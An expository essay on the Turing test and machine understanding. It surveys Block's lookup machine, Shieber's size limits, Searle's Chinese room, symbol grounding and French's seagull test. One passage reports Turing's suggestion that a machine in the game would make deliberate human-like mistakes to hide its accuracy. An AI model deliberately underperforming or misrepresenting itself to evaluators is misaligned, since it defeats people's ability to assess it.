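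McDermott allowed the interrogator up to 500 characters per turn. There are about 10^988 possible strings of 500 characters, but most are gibberish, so he restricted the interrogator to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for names and punctuation. That still left about 10^367 possible remarks. He put the total for 50 exchanges at roughly 10^17,500. Multiplying his figures gives 10^18,350, but the difference doesn't matter in practice at this scale.

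Programming tricks could save some space. For example, the machine could store a name the interrogator gives and insert it later, instead of having a separate branch for every possible name. McDermott objects that nobody has a short list of tricks that would shrink the table enough. Anyone who seriously tried to shrink it would have to work out how people keep track of topics and use what they know, which is ordinary AI research. The resulting machine might no longer be obviously stupid.

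Block thought the table's size didn't matter because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and such a claim has to hold in every possible universe. No universe contains a married bachelor, whatever its laws of physics. Likewise, if intelligence just is the capacity for sensible conversation, no universe could contain an unintelligent machine with that capacity. He also suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible in some universe, in which case the whole table could fit into a space the size of a human head.

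This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as a capacity for conversation, but it doesn't much help someone who has just talked to a real machine and wants to know whether it is intelligent, because we can be sure that a real machine doesn't contain 10^150 conversations.

### The test as an interactive proof

Shieber agrees with Block that passing the test doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that the test can rule out the lookup machine with a tiny chance of error, assuming the machine has to fit inside the universe. He borrows the idea of an "interactive proof" from computer science, in which a "verifier" asks a "prover" unpredictable questions until luck can no longer plausibly explain the right answers.

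His example uses two large networks of dots joined by lines. The prover says that they have different structures. Checking this directly would take the verifier too long, so it secretly picks one of the networks, rearranges the dots without changing the connections, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the structures are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess and will be right half the time, so its chance of being right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

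A Turing test has to establish a general capacity, so Shieber adds an argument from sampling. If you throw enough darts at random at a board and three quarters land in a red area, you can be fairly confident that more than half the board is red. Similarly, suppose a machine has the general capacity if it would reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations. The interrogators sample *k* conversations at random, and the machine passes if its replies are sensible in at least three quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16).

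This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Shieber gives 1 in 10^10 for 300 conversations, but his formula yields about 1 in 140 million. Reaching his figure would take about 370 conversations. The thresholds of a half and three quarters are examples, and other choices would change the number of conversations needed but not the principle.

Sampling also helps to detect memorisation. If the conversations were known in advance, a machine could store answers for only those few, which would take little space. But to do well on a random sample, it must store answers for a large share of all possible conversations, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Storing answers for only half of them saves no more space than making each conversation one bit shorter.

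Shieber then works out how long a conversation has to be before no table could cover it. He starts with the smallest region of space that could store a bit, which is about 10^−35 metres across. This allows 10^105 bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could have affected any given place has a volume of at most about 10^79 cubic metres, so it could hold at most about 10^184 bits. He rounds this up to 10^200.

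The number of possible conversations doubles with each added bit, so a table of 10^200 bits could cover conversations of at most about 670 bits. English text carries about one bit of information per character because much of it is predictable. The limit is therefore about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

These assumptions are very generous to the lookup machine. According to the holographic principle in physics, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, not its volume, which reduces the universe's total to about 10^120 bits. This limit applies even if matter is infinitely divisible, so Shieber rejects Block's suggestion of a table the size of a head. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit on conversation length would rise only to about 800 words.

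Shieber's estimate of "less than a minute" is a little optimistic, because he uses the speed of speech, while Turing tests use typing. Only the interrogator's words count, since the machine has one stored reply to each remark. Someone who types 40 words a minute needs three and a half minutes to type 140 words, so a five-minute test with two witnesses could be too short. Under the holographic limit, about 80 words are enough, and typing them takes two minutes. An hour-long test is ample in either case.

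### What a pass proves on Shieber's account

A machine that passes enough tests of sufficient length almost certainly has a general capacity for sensible conversation and doesn't rely on a complete table of replies. Concluding that it is intelligent also requires the compact claim. *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (Shieber, 2006), which gives a shorter version of the argument, uses a form of that claim as a premise without proving it. Shieber says that he has answered only Block's objection and that another might succeed. That seems to me an accurate description of the logic, and it leaves the test in a much stronger position than Block's article did.

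The proof also depends on how the interrogators behave. Shieber's error rates assume random, independent samples from all possible conversations, but people don't talk at random. Many will say hello and ask about the weather or the witness's job. A machine with stored replies for the few million most common conversations might do well with lazy interrogators, even though it would fail in almost all possible conversations. Shieber points out that interrogators can also do better than random sampling by using what they learned in one test to design the next.

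For the same reason, a transcript proves very little to anyone who wasn't there. Researchers who know what their program does well can produce an impressive conversation by asking only about that. Shieber calls this a "cooked demo" and says the only way to be certain you aren't seeing one is to ask the questions yourself. The organisers also have to isolate the machine, because otherwise it could pass by relaying a person's replies. Shieber gives a six-line program that passes two tests at once by forwarding each interrogator's messages to the other, like the man who played the two grandmasters.

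### Whose intelligence the machine displays

One reply to Block is that the test gives the right result even for the lookup machine, because the interrogators detect the real intelligence of the people who wrote its answers. McDermott quotes a version of this from Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that if a programmer wrote the machine's answers, both sets of answers come from human beings, and the interrogator is only guessing which set arrived by computer.

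Block agrees that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a good pun, the programmers might say that their colleague Jones was clever to think of it. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also passes on somebody else's intelligence. But he notes that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering, whereas the programmers finished their work before the interrogator typed anything.

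McDermott doesn't think this difference matters. He imagines an actor who answers the interrogator live, which would obviously be cheating. He then imagines a huge crowd of actors who prepare a reply to every possible next remark, so that the machine can play back whichever one fits. The crowd works two remarks ahead, then three, until it has recorded the whole table before the test begins. He sees no point at which this stops being cheating, so he concludes that the rules should exclude any table that actors produced.

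But excluding the table for this reason concedes part of Block's point, because it relies on knowing where the replies came from, which behaviourism was supposed to make irrelevant. The interrogator can't tell from the conversation whether the replies come from the machine's own thinking or from a recording of someone else's. This reason also doesn't exclude a table that came into existence by accident, though such a table is too unlikely to matter in practice.

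### Whether the machine might be intelligent after all

McDermott also argues that we can't just assume the lookup machine is unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind that was as intelligent as she is. The model reads a remark, works out a reply using what it knows, updates its knowledge and waits for the next remark. Since there are finitely many possible remarks, a programmer could replace the first round of this process with an enormous list of instructions of the form "if the remark is this, print that". The programmer could do the same for every later round, until only a list equivalent to Block's table was left.

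Programmers make smaller changes of this kind to speed up ordinary software. The replies stay the same at every step, so McDermott asks at which step the model stops being intelligent. He finds no plausible one and concludes that if the model had mental states, the table has them too. He thinks people are misled because they picture a clerk looking things up instead of considering the table as a whole.

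This argument has two problems. The first is that a series of small changes can remove something even if no single change does, just as pulling out a man's hairs one by one eventually makes him bald. The second is that McDermott calls the conversion mindless, but to fill in the table's replies, it has to carry out the model's own calculations on each remark. If those calculations amount to thinking when the model talks to someone, it is hard to see why they wouldn't during the conversion. The finished table would then be a recording of the model's thoughts. McDermott excluded tables made by actors because they were only recordings of the actors' thoughts, and it isn't clear why a table made from an intelligent model should be any different.

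He does show that the table is less trivial than it looks, since its contents might record an enormous amount of intelligent work. But Block's fourth premise is about what the machine does when someone talks to it, and I think that premise is still much more plausible than its denial.

### Whether Block misread Turing

Łupkowski accuses Block, along with Lem, Shannon, McCarthy and the philosopher John Searle (whose "Chinese room" he treats as a similar case), of attacking a straw man by assuming that Turing was defining intelligence. Turing said in 1952 that he didn't want to define thinking, and he suggested the name "Grade A" for machines that passed, to "avoid begging the question" of whether they think. Łupkowski compares a pass to a score on an intelligence test, which psychologists distinguish from both a person's underlying potential and the ability they show in everyday life. He thinks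 Turing wanted only to identify a class of machines that could do well in the game.

This is only partly fair to Block. In both versions of his argument, he writes of Turing's definition of intelligence but also acknowledges that Turing was willing to settle for a sufficient condition. Proudfoot's objection is more precise. She says that an imaginary machine is no counterexample, a point she and Copeland have also made against Block. Whether Turing meant only the actual world matters a lot, though McDermott doesn't see why. "Every machine that passes is intelligent" could be true of every machine anyone ever builds, even if it is false of some machine in a universe where atoms can store more information.

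Block's argument still applies to anyone who thinks that passing the test guarantees intelligence, whether or not Turing thought so.

Łupkowski also stresses that Turing wanted repeated tests. This is a minor problem for the lookup machine, because the tree version always gives the same replies to the same remarks, and interrogators who compared notes might notice. The programmers could solve this by storing several trees.

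His other objection is that no machine could have a complete set of answers. He relies on a result that he and Andrzej Wiśniewski published in 2011 about a question-and-answer game with no limit on its length. Some languages contain questions whose possible answers no algorithm can list. In such a language, a persistent interrogator will eventually ask something that the machine's algorithm can't answer correctly, and the machine will lose. But as Łupkowski and Wiśniewski themselves say, this happens whether or not the machine thinks. Block's machine also only has to reply sensibly for an hour, and it can respond to a question it can't answer by suggesting that the interrogator ask someone else.

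### Whether language models are lookup machines

Large language models can't be carrying on conversations with a complete lookup table, though people sometimes dismiss them as giant lookup tables. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) of 16 bits each, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits in total. By Shieber's method, a complete table of this size could cover only about 44 bits of conversation, so it would fail once the interrogator had typed about 44 characters, or nine words. Models routinely carry on conversations hundreds of times longer than that.

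Language models also work differently from Block's machine, which looks up finished replies. A model builds each reply one word or piece of a word at a time, using the same parameters for every conversation. It can usually apply what it has learned to a misspelling it has never seen, whereas Block's programmers would need to add an entry for every misspelling of a question.

A model can memorise a lot, including famous poems, without being a complete table. Block suggested a hybrid that would combine a fairly small number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, designed to do only as well as most people. An interrogator who asks familiar questions will find it hard to tell such a hybrid from a machine that can reason.

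Recent evidence makes the hybrid a poor description of the strongest models. By 2026 they were doing research-level mathematics, and a new proof can't be a stored reply because nobody had written it down before. The "circuits" that Hanna and colleagues studied in 2025 are smaller-scale evidence for the same conclusion, since one part of a network handles many examples of a task, while a list needs a separate entry for each. Neither finding shows how much of an ordinary chat comes from memory, which probably depends on how often people have written about the topic.

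McDermott's conversion would work on language models too. With unlimited space, someone could run a model on every possible hour-long conversation and store its replies in a lookup table. No interrogator could tell the two apart, but the table wouldn't fit in the universe, while the model fits on ordinary computers. To produce so many suitable replies from so little storage, the model has to exploit regularities, such as the fact that one method of addition works for all numbers. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the late 1990s that a machine should have to show this kind of compression as well as pass the Turing test.

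Using general regularities to deal with new cases is close to what Block thought his machine lacked, so his example gives us no reason to deny that language models are intelligent. His conclusion that it matters how a machine produces its replies still applies to them. People wrote the text that the models learned from, but that doesn't mean every reply repeats what someone wrote. If a model makes a pun that appears nowhere in its training text, it didn't copy the pun from a person who thought of it first. Block said that a machine with its own ability to learn and solve problems would deserve the credit for what it did, even if its designers had made it intelligent.

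## Conversation without understanding

John Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that even a computer that answered questions as well as a native speaker would understand nothing, however sophisticated its program. Language models have since raised the related question of whether words can mean anything to a machine that has learned them only from other words.

### Searle in the room

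Searle started from a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program can answer no, although nothing in the story states this. It relies on a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some supporters of AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

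Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the symbols he hands back are answers. Eventually these answers are as good as a native speaker's, and people outside find them as good as his answers to questions about English stories. But he understands the English, while the Chinese is just "meaningless squiggles" to him.

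A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. His target is "strong AI", the view that the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
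2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

In 1984, Searle added a more general argument. Programs deal only with syntax (the shapes and order of symbols), whereas minds have semantics (their thoughts are about things). Syntax is not enough for semantics, so no program is enough for a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this by noting that recipes are also only syntax, and syntax isn't enough to make anything crumbly, yet people who follow recipes produce crumbly cakes. A running program is likewise a physical process and may have properties that the written program lacks. Searle answers that the physical details can't matter to strong AI, because the same program could run on something that plainly doesn't understand Chinese, such as Searle himself.

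Searle's argument covers far more machines than Block's does. It applies to "any formal program you like", whether the program looks up its replies or works them out, so Shieber's calculations about storage don't help against it. Someone running a program by hand would be very slow. At one calculation a second, a single pass through a language model with a trillion parameters would take more than 30,000 years. Dennett thought speed was essential to intelligence, but Searle's claim is about understanding, which slow thinking doesn't obviously prevent.

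Searle's argument also doesn't settle whether the machine is intelligent. A fast enough version of the room could be intelligent without understanding anything on Legg and Hutter's definition, but not if intelligence requires understanding. Searle accepts that machines can think and denies only that running a program is enough. He regards the brain as a machine, and he accepts that an artificial one with the same causal powers would think too.

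### The systems reply

Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system. The whole system, including the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, may understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle found it hard to believe that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese if the man alone did not. He also argued that he could memorise the rules, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese.

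But memorising the program might put a second mind in Searle's head without giving him access to it. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that help us catch cricket balls, although most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. The answers won't describe Searle's height, breakfast or politics. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone whose memories and opinions differ from Searle's, so we can learn little from his own failure to understand them.

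Searle replies that this supposed second mind would understand Chinese no better than he does, since it would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He also accuses his critics of begging the question, because their only reason to believe in a second mind is that the Chinese answers are good, and the argument is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding.

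Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't establish that anything in the room understands Chinese. But his conclusion requires that nothing in the room does, and he can say only that he himself wouldn't understand it. The exchange therefore provides neither a counterexample to the claim that passing the Turing test guarantees understanding nor a reason to believe it.

### Robots and simulated brains

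In the robot reply, critics accept that a computer shut in a room wouldn't know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a body with a camera, arms and legs so that it could learn about hamburgers much as a child does. Searle responds by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He adds that the critics already concede his main point by requiring something besides a program.

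Jerry Fodor, one of the main architects of the theory that thinking is computation, made that concession in 1980 but rejected the rest. He argued that a little man in the robot's head may be the wrong kind of connection between symbols and the world, but that it doesn't follow that every connection is wrong. This seems fair. Searle's conclusion about programs alone stands, and whether a robot could understand remains an open question.

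In the brain-simulator reply, a program copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions. Searle replaces the computer with a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and has a man turn the valves. The right answers come out at the end, but he thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argues that they reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

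Paul and Patricia Churchland reply that no single neuron understands English either, although the whole brain does. They compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light isn't made of electromagnetic waves. The theory is correct, but nobody can wave a magnet fast enough to produce visible light. Intuitions about water pipes may be just as unreliable, since nobody can picture billions of them working together. The comparison with rain doesn't settle the matter, because a simulated calculator gives real sums. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or more like arithmetic, and the water-pipe example provides no independent reason to prefer either view.

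Much like Moor, Searle concedes that convincing behaviour is evidence of thought, though further facts can overturn it. If a robot acted just like a person, he writes, it would be rational and even "irresistible" to suppose that it had thoughts about things, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would withdraw this judgement on learning that the robot ran on a formal program, because he thinks no program is a suitable mechanism for thought, a claim he bases on the Chinese room argument.

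### Harnad's dictionary and the total Turing test

In 1990, Stevan Harnad, who has defended Searle against the systems reply, gave a more specific account of what the computer lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell his example of someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who interpret them.

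His solution was to connect symbols to the senses. The system would store likenesses of what its sensors receive and learn which features distinguish, say, a coconut from a mango. His "total" Turing test might therefore require a robot to fetch the coconut, whereas the ordinary test would only require a machine to describe one.

The total test checks directly whether a machine can find the things it talks about. But it would fail a paralysed person who understands language, and Turing hid the witnesses to avoid that kind of unfairness. It would not satisfy Searle either, because he could operate the robot from inside without understanding the conversation. Harnad himself argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols might still lack the feeling of understanding.

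Coelho Mollo and Millière object that linking words to sensory records only links one kind of representation to another, which leaves unexplained why the records are about coconuts. They imagine a model trained on complete recordings of everything millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would have detailed information about how coconuts look and feel, but like a language model, it would be connected to them only through data.

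### The octopus on the telegraph line

Harnad aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, extended the demand for grounding to language models. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to communicate, and understanding as working out the intention behind an expression. They argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because text contains the expressions but not the intentions.

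In one thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it detects statistical patterns so well that it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

Small talk goes well, because the messages only have to be coherent. Next, A describes a catapult she has invented for coconuts and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes that B wrote this and works out what B would have meant by it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who begs for help making a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has nothing useful to offer, and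 Bender and Koller say it would fail the Turing test at this point if A survived. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when they sent it a similar plea.

Searle supposes that the machine converses perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that one trained only on text will eventually give replies that expose its lack of understanding. This prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. Bender and Koller had thought that the octopus in their thought experiment would need to memorise infinitely many replies, since people always have new things to say. Models don't need to do this because they generalise from what they have learned.

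A failure wouldn't have proved much either, because a castaway who knew nothing about bears might also give A useless advice, though the word "bear" would mean something to him. Sugawara and Tsugita think the octopus test has severe drawbacks as a test of understanding, similar to those of Turing's. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) accepts that the octopus lacks crucial information and that a simple test reveals this, but denies that such models are therefore incapable of understanding in general.

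Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't pick up German. Babies learning English can learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a live experimenter speaks to them, but not when they watch a screen. These findings are good evidence that children need interaction. They don't show that pictures would solve a machine's problem, since television has pictures, and they provide little evidence about a system that learns in a very different way from vastly more text.

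### Whether a model's words refer

A model's words might refer to coconuts even if the model could never identify one. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants that happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, a student in a logic class, who texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this. Even if Luke has never read anything else about Peano, he refers to him because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

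The example illustrates externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and on other speakers, not just on what the speaker knows. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech", partly because they leave the distinction to experts. A language model's training text also has a history, much of it involving people who have handled coconuts and climbed beeches. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer, since that depends on whether a model belongs to the relevant community of speakers.

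*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes how a model's words could have meaning without any such membership. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means because the copier reproduced it, even though the copier doesn't understand it. The meaning of a model's words could be borrowed in the same way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that the history of a word's use isn't enough to determine what it means in a given sentence. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Both uses of "bat" have long histories, so history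 can't determine which one she meant. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines what its sentence means. They extend the argument to every word, since any string of letters could belong to many possible languages.

This is a strong objection to relying on history alone, but it is weaker against a model that treats the two kinds of bat differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that language models represent a word according to its context, so "bat" in a story about caves should get a different internal representation from "bat" in a report on a cricket match. The difference also affects what the model writes next, which is part of what a speaker's intention does, but it may not amount to an intention.

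Some of the disagreement is about what "meaning" covers. The logician Gottlob Frege distinguished a word's reference, the thing it refers to, from its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models may capture something like sense even if their words don't refer directly to the world.

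### Images, tools and feedback from action

Bender and Koller's argument applies only to systems that learn from text alone. They allow that photographs or records of interaction could supply some of what text lacks. They accept that even computer code might provide partial grounding if it includes tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs. Many current systems take in images, use tools and learn from the results, so the octopus is a poor model for them.

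Images may matter less than one might expect, because text already carries a lot of information about how things look. In one experiment described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, researchers gave GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colours, and it then did well at producing codes for others. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map the numbers a language model uses for words onto those a vision model uses for pictures, starting from very few matched pairs. But resemblance isn't enough for reference. If a map of an invented island happened to match a real island, it still wouldn't be a map of that real island.

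Coelho Mollo and Millière require two further things. The representation must have a causal connection to what it represents, though the connection can pass through other people, as it does for most people who talk about enriched uranium. The system must also have learned in a way that gives the representation the function of matching the world, so that it can be mistaken. Training a model to predict the next word only sets a standard for which word is correct. But developers also have people rank a model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and then train the model to give answers that people would rank highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can make even a text-only model's words refer to things in the world.

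Some systems that process images or control robots also fail to meet this standard. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, but it was never trained to say anything true. The robot system SayCan used a language model to break instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps, but the model didn't learn from whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, a program in a virtual world learned the invented name "dax" for an object, and its training rewarded it for picking up the right object.

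The argument is weakest where it relies on human rankings. People reward answers they believe, so a model might learn what convinces them rather than what is true. This objection applies less to feedback from action, because whether a program produces the right output doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. A system that learns from such results has a better claim to be talking about the world than the octopus does. Still, Coelho Mollo and Millière don't conclude that such a system understands anything. Representing something doesn't require understanding it, since nerve cells in the visual system represent edges without understanding what an edge is.

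None of this would persuade Searle, because images, rankings and test results all reach a computer as more symbols, and he could adjust the model's numbers by hand without knowing anything about apples. His objection is therefore no stronger or weaker against the newest systems than it was against Schank's programs.

### What happens to communicative competence

People who doubt that passing the test shows intelligence often make the weaker claim that it shows only an ability to communicate. If the objections in this section succeed, that claim may also be too strong. A machine that means nothing by its words has no communicative intention, so on accounts like Grice's it hasn't communicated. On Bender and Koller's definitions, the octopus doesn't communicate either, because it only sends signals that A gives meaning to.

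If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about reference, a chatbot's output could be meaningful without being an act of communication. Its statement that a shop closes at five could be about the shop, and false, even if the chatbot intends nothing by it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the output has meaning, but they accept that people can gain true beliefs and knowledge from it.

If communicative competence is defined purely as performance, a machine is competent when its contributions to a conversation are suitable, whatever produces them. By this standard, the octopus was competent at small talk but not at helping someone fend off a bear. A pass is still direct evidence of competence in this sense, at least for the kinds of conversation the interrogators tried.

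But Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by performance. Someone who judges communication by performance but intelligence by what goes on inside will conclude that a pass shows only the ability to communicate, but they must justify using different standards. Searle's argument challenges a pass as evidence of either ability if both require understanding, and of neither if both are judged by performance. In the second case, a pass is evidence of intelligence to the extent that the interrogators' questions required solving unfamiliar problems.

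## What passing shows and what failing shows

Turing expected success in his game to mean a lot more than failure, which he thought would mean rather little. He admitted that the odds might be "weighted too heavily against the machine". A man pretending to be a computer would be given away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and it seems no fairer to make a computer pretend to be a man. Machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he thought "we need not be troubled" by it if a machine can be built that plays the game well.

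This reply is sensible if passing is sufficient but not necessary for thinking. An entrance exam that many able candidates fail can still be a good guide to those who pass. On this view, passing shows that intelligence is possible and failing shows nothing, though both claims need some care.

### What "possible" could mean

"Passing shows that intelligence is possible" could mean that a pass proves that machines can be intelligent. A single intelligent machine would prove this, but a pass guarantees that the machine is intelligent only if passing is sufficient for intelligence. So nobody can consistently say that a pass proves that machines can be intelligent but doesn't guarantee that this one is. Someone who treats a pass as evidence, not proof, can make a weaker claim. If a pass makes it 90 per cent likely that this machine is intelligent, it must be at least 90 per cent likely that machine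 intelligence is possible.

The sentence could also mean that this machine may be intelligent, for all anyone knows. That doesn't require passing to be sufficient for intelligence, but it was usually true before the test as well. If failing shows nothing, it would also have been true after a failure, so the pass made no difference. A pass is informative in this sense only if a failure would have been evidence against the machine's intelligence, which contradicts the second half of the short version.

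On a third reading, a pass removes one reason for doubt. Turing collected claims of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be having a sense of humour, using words properly, learning from experience or enjoying strawberries and cream. He noted that people seldom supported these claims, and he thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and useless for anything but one narrow job. Descartes's claim that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said is of the same kind. A machine that passed a long, unrestricted test would refute it, even if the machine was not intelligent.

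Only the third reading is consistent with both the claim that passing is not sufficient and the claim that failing shows nothing. It is also modest, since someone who doubts that machines can think because they lack feelings or only follow programs can still have those doubts after a machine passes.

### Failing for the wrong reasons

A machine could be intelligent and still fail the test. One simple example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. The human witness is trying to help the interrogator, so the question "Are you a machine?" would expose the machine immediately.

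Intelligent creatures might also fail if their way of life is different from ours, or if their languages follow very different conventions about what to say and what to leave unsaid. Even if any two intelligent beings could hold some kind of conversation with good translators, as the encyclopedia suggests, that wouldn't be enough to pass for a human being.

Bruce Edmonds and Carlos Gershenson point out that even a person with influenza might fail. In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012), they also describe people who keep their old memories but can barely form new ones. Such a person seems normal for a while, but a longer conversation reveals the problem. They think human intelligence developed mainly for living in groups, so a machine would need a long time in a human culture before it could pass. A machine fresh from its designers might fail however well it reasoned,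 simply because it had never lived among people. (Language models, which came later, get a good deal of human culture from text.)

Edmonds and Gershenson go further and deny that general intelligence exists. They see no single scale on which to rank rats and people, for instance, since rats can be better than people at finding their way through mazes. They still think it would be hard to deny that a machine that passed the test was intelligent, since we credit other people with intelligence on much the same basis.

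A machine could also fail by being too good at something. Turing imagined an interrogator who sets arithmetic problems and identifies the machine by its "deadly accuracy". He answered that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. These would have to be mistakes that people make, such as forgetting to carry a one or swapping two digits, because random errors would look odd. A machine that can't fake human mistakes lacks some knowledge about people, but it may still be able to do arithmetic.

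According to the encyclopedia, these cases are not objections to Turing, because he never claimed that everything intelligent would pass the test. They do count against treating failure as proof that a machine is not intelligent.

### The seagull test

The psychologist Robert French agreed with this defence of Turing but thought it made the test nearly useless. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines a Nordic island whose inhabitants have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. They reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that; staying up, because clouds and balloons do that; and having wings and feathers, because penguins have both.

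The philosophers give up on defining flight and adopt a test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a supposed flying machine, and they may run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they conclude that the machine can fly. They tell inventors not to worry about a bad result, because "failing the Test proves nothing".

The islanders' test correctly excludes bullets and soap bubbles. But helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would also fail it, and so would probably anything else that wasn't a seagull, perhaps even a seagull from another island. It is a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French thinks the Turing test is likewise a test for thinking like a human being.

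He accepts that whatever passes is intelligent. But he argues that nothing is likely to pass unless it has experienced the world much as people have, so the test will never show that the machines anyone wants to assess are intelligent. He adds that the test can't measure degrees of intelligence. Dogs are more intelligent than sparrows, and sparrows more than spiders, but all of them would fail.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford made a similar complaint in a 1995 criticism of the test, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia. They say the test can detect only complete success, because a man who failed to seem feminine in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose Turing's original game. Proudfoot replies that the organisers can make the machine's task easier or harder by varying the human witness's age or skill with language. That would produce a scale of sorts, but a spider, like anything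 else that can't type, would still be at the bottom.

### Would you call a teddy bear Flugly?

French argues that machines would fail what he calls "subcognitive" questions, which draw on associations that people pick up over a lifetime without noticing. One kind uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure this in a group of people the day before the test, give both witnesses the same task, and identify as the human the one whose times are closer to the group's average.

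Another kind of question looks like ordinary conversation. The interrogator asks the witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as a name for a new Kellogg's breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French thinks "Flugblogs" is an awful name for a cereal because it calls up "thug", "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" suits the bear because it calls up "cuddly", and the "ugly" in it suggests the Ugly Duckling. Neither word is in a dictionary, and an interrogator could make up endless others.

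If someone objects to invented words, the interrogator can use everyday ones and ask for ratings of radios as musical instruments, pens as weapons or dry leaves as hiding places. No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who has played in a pile of them will see the connection. French doesn't think the rules could exclude such questions, because questions about jokes, poetry and analogies depend on the same associations. He imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would experience cycling, crowded corridors and long trousers differently, and he thinks enough questions would reveal this, although nobody believes that intelligence depends on where the eyes are.

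In the Stanford Encyclopedia, Graham Oppy and David Dowe doubt that these questions would work so well. The organisers could hide reaction times, just as Turing hid voices. Few interrogators would think of asking for such ratings, and people may not agree on them. One of the two finds "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear because it resembles "fugly", slang from their student days, and they suspect that small children would be delighted to eat Flugblogs. Associations also change. "Blog" was not a word in 1990, but today it may be the first thing "Flugblogs" brings to mind.

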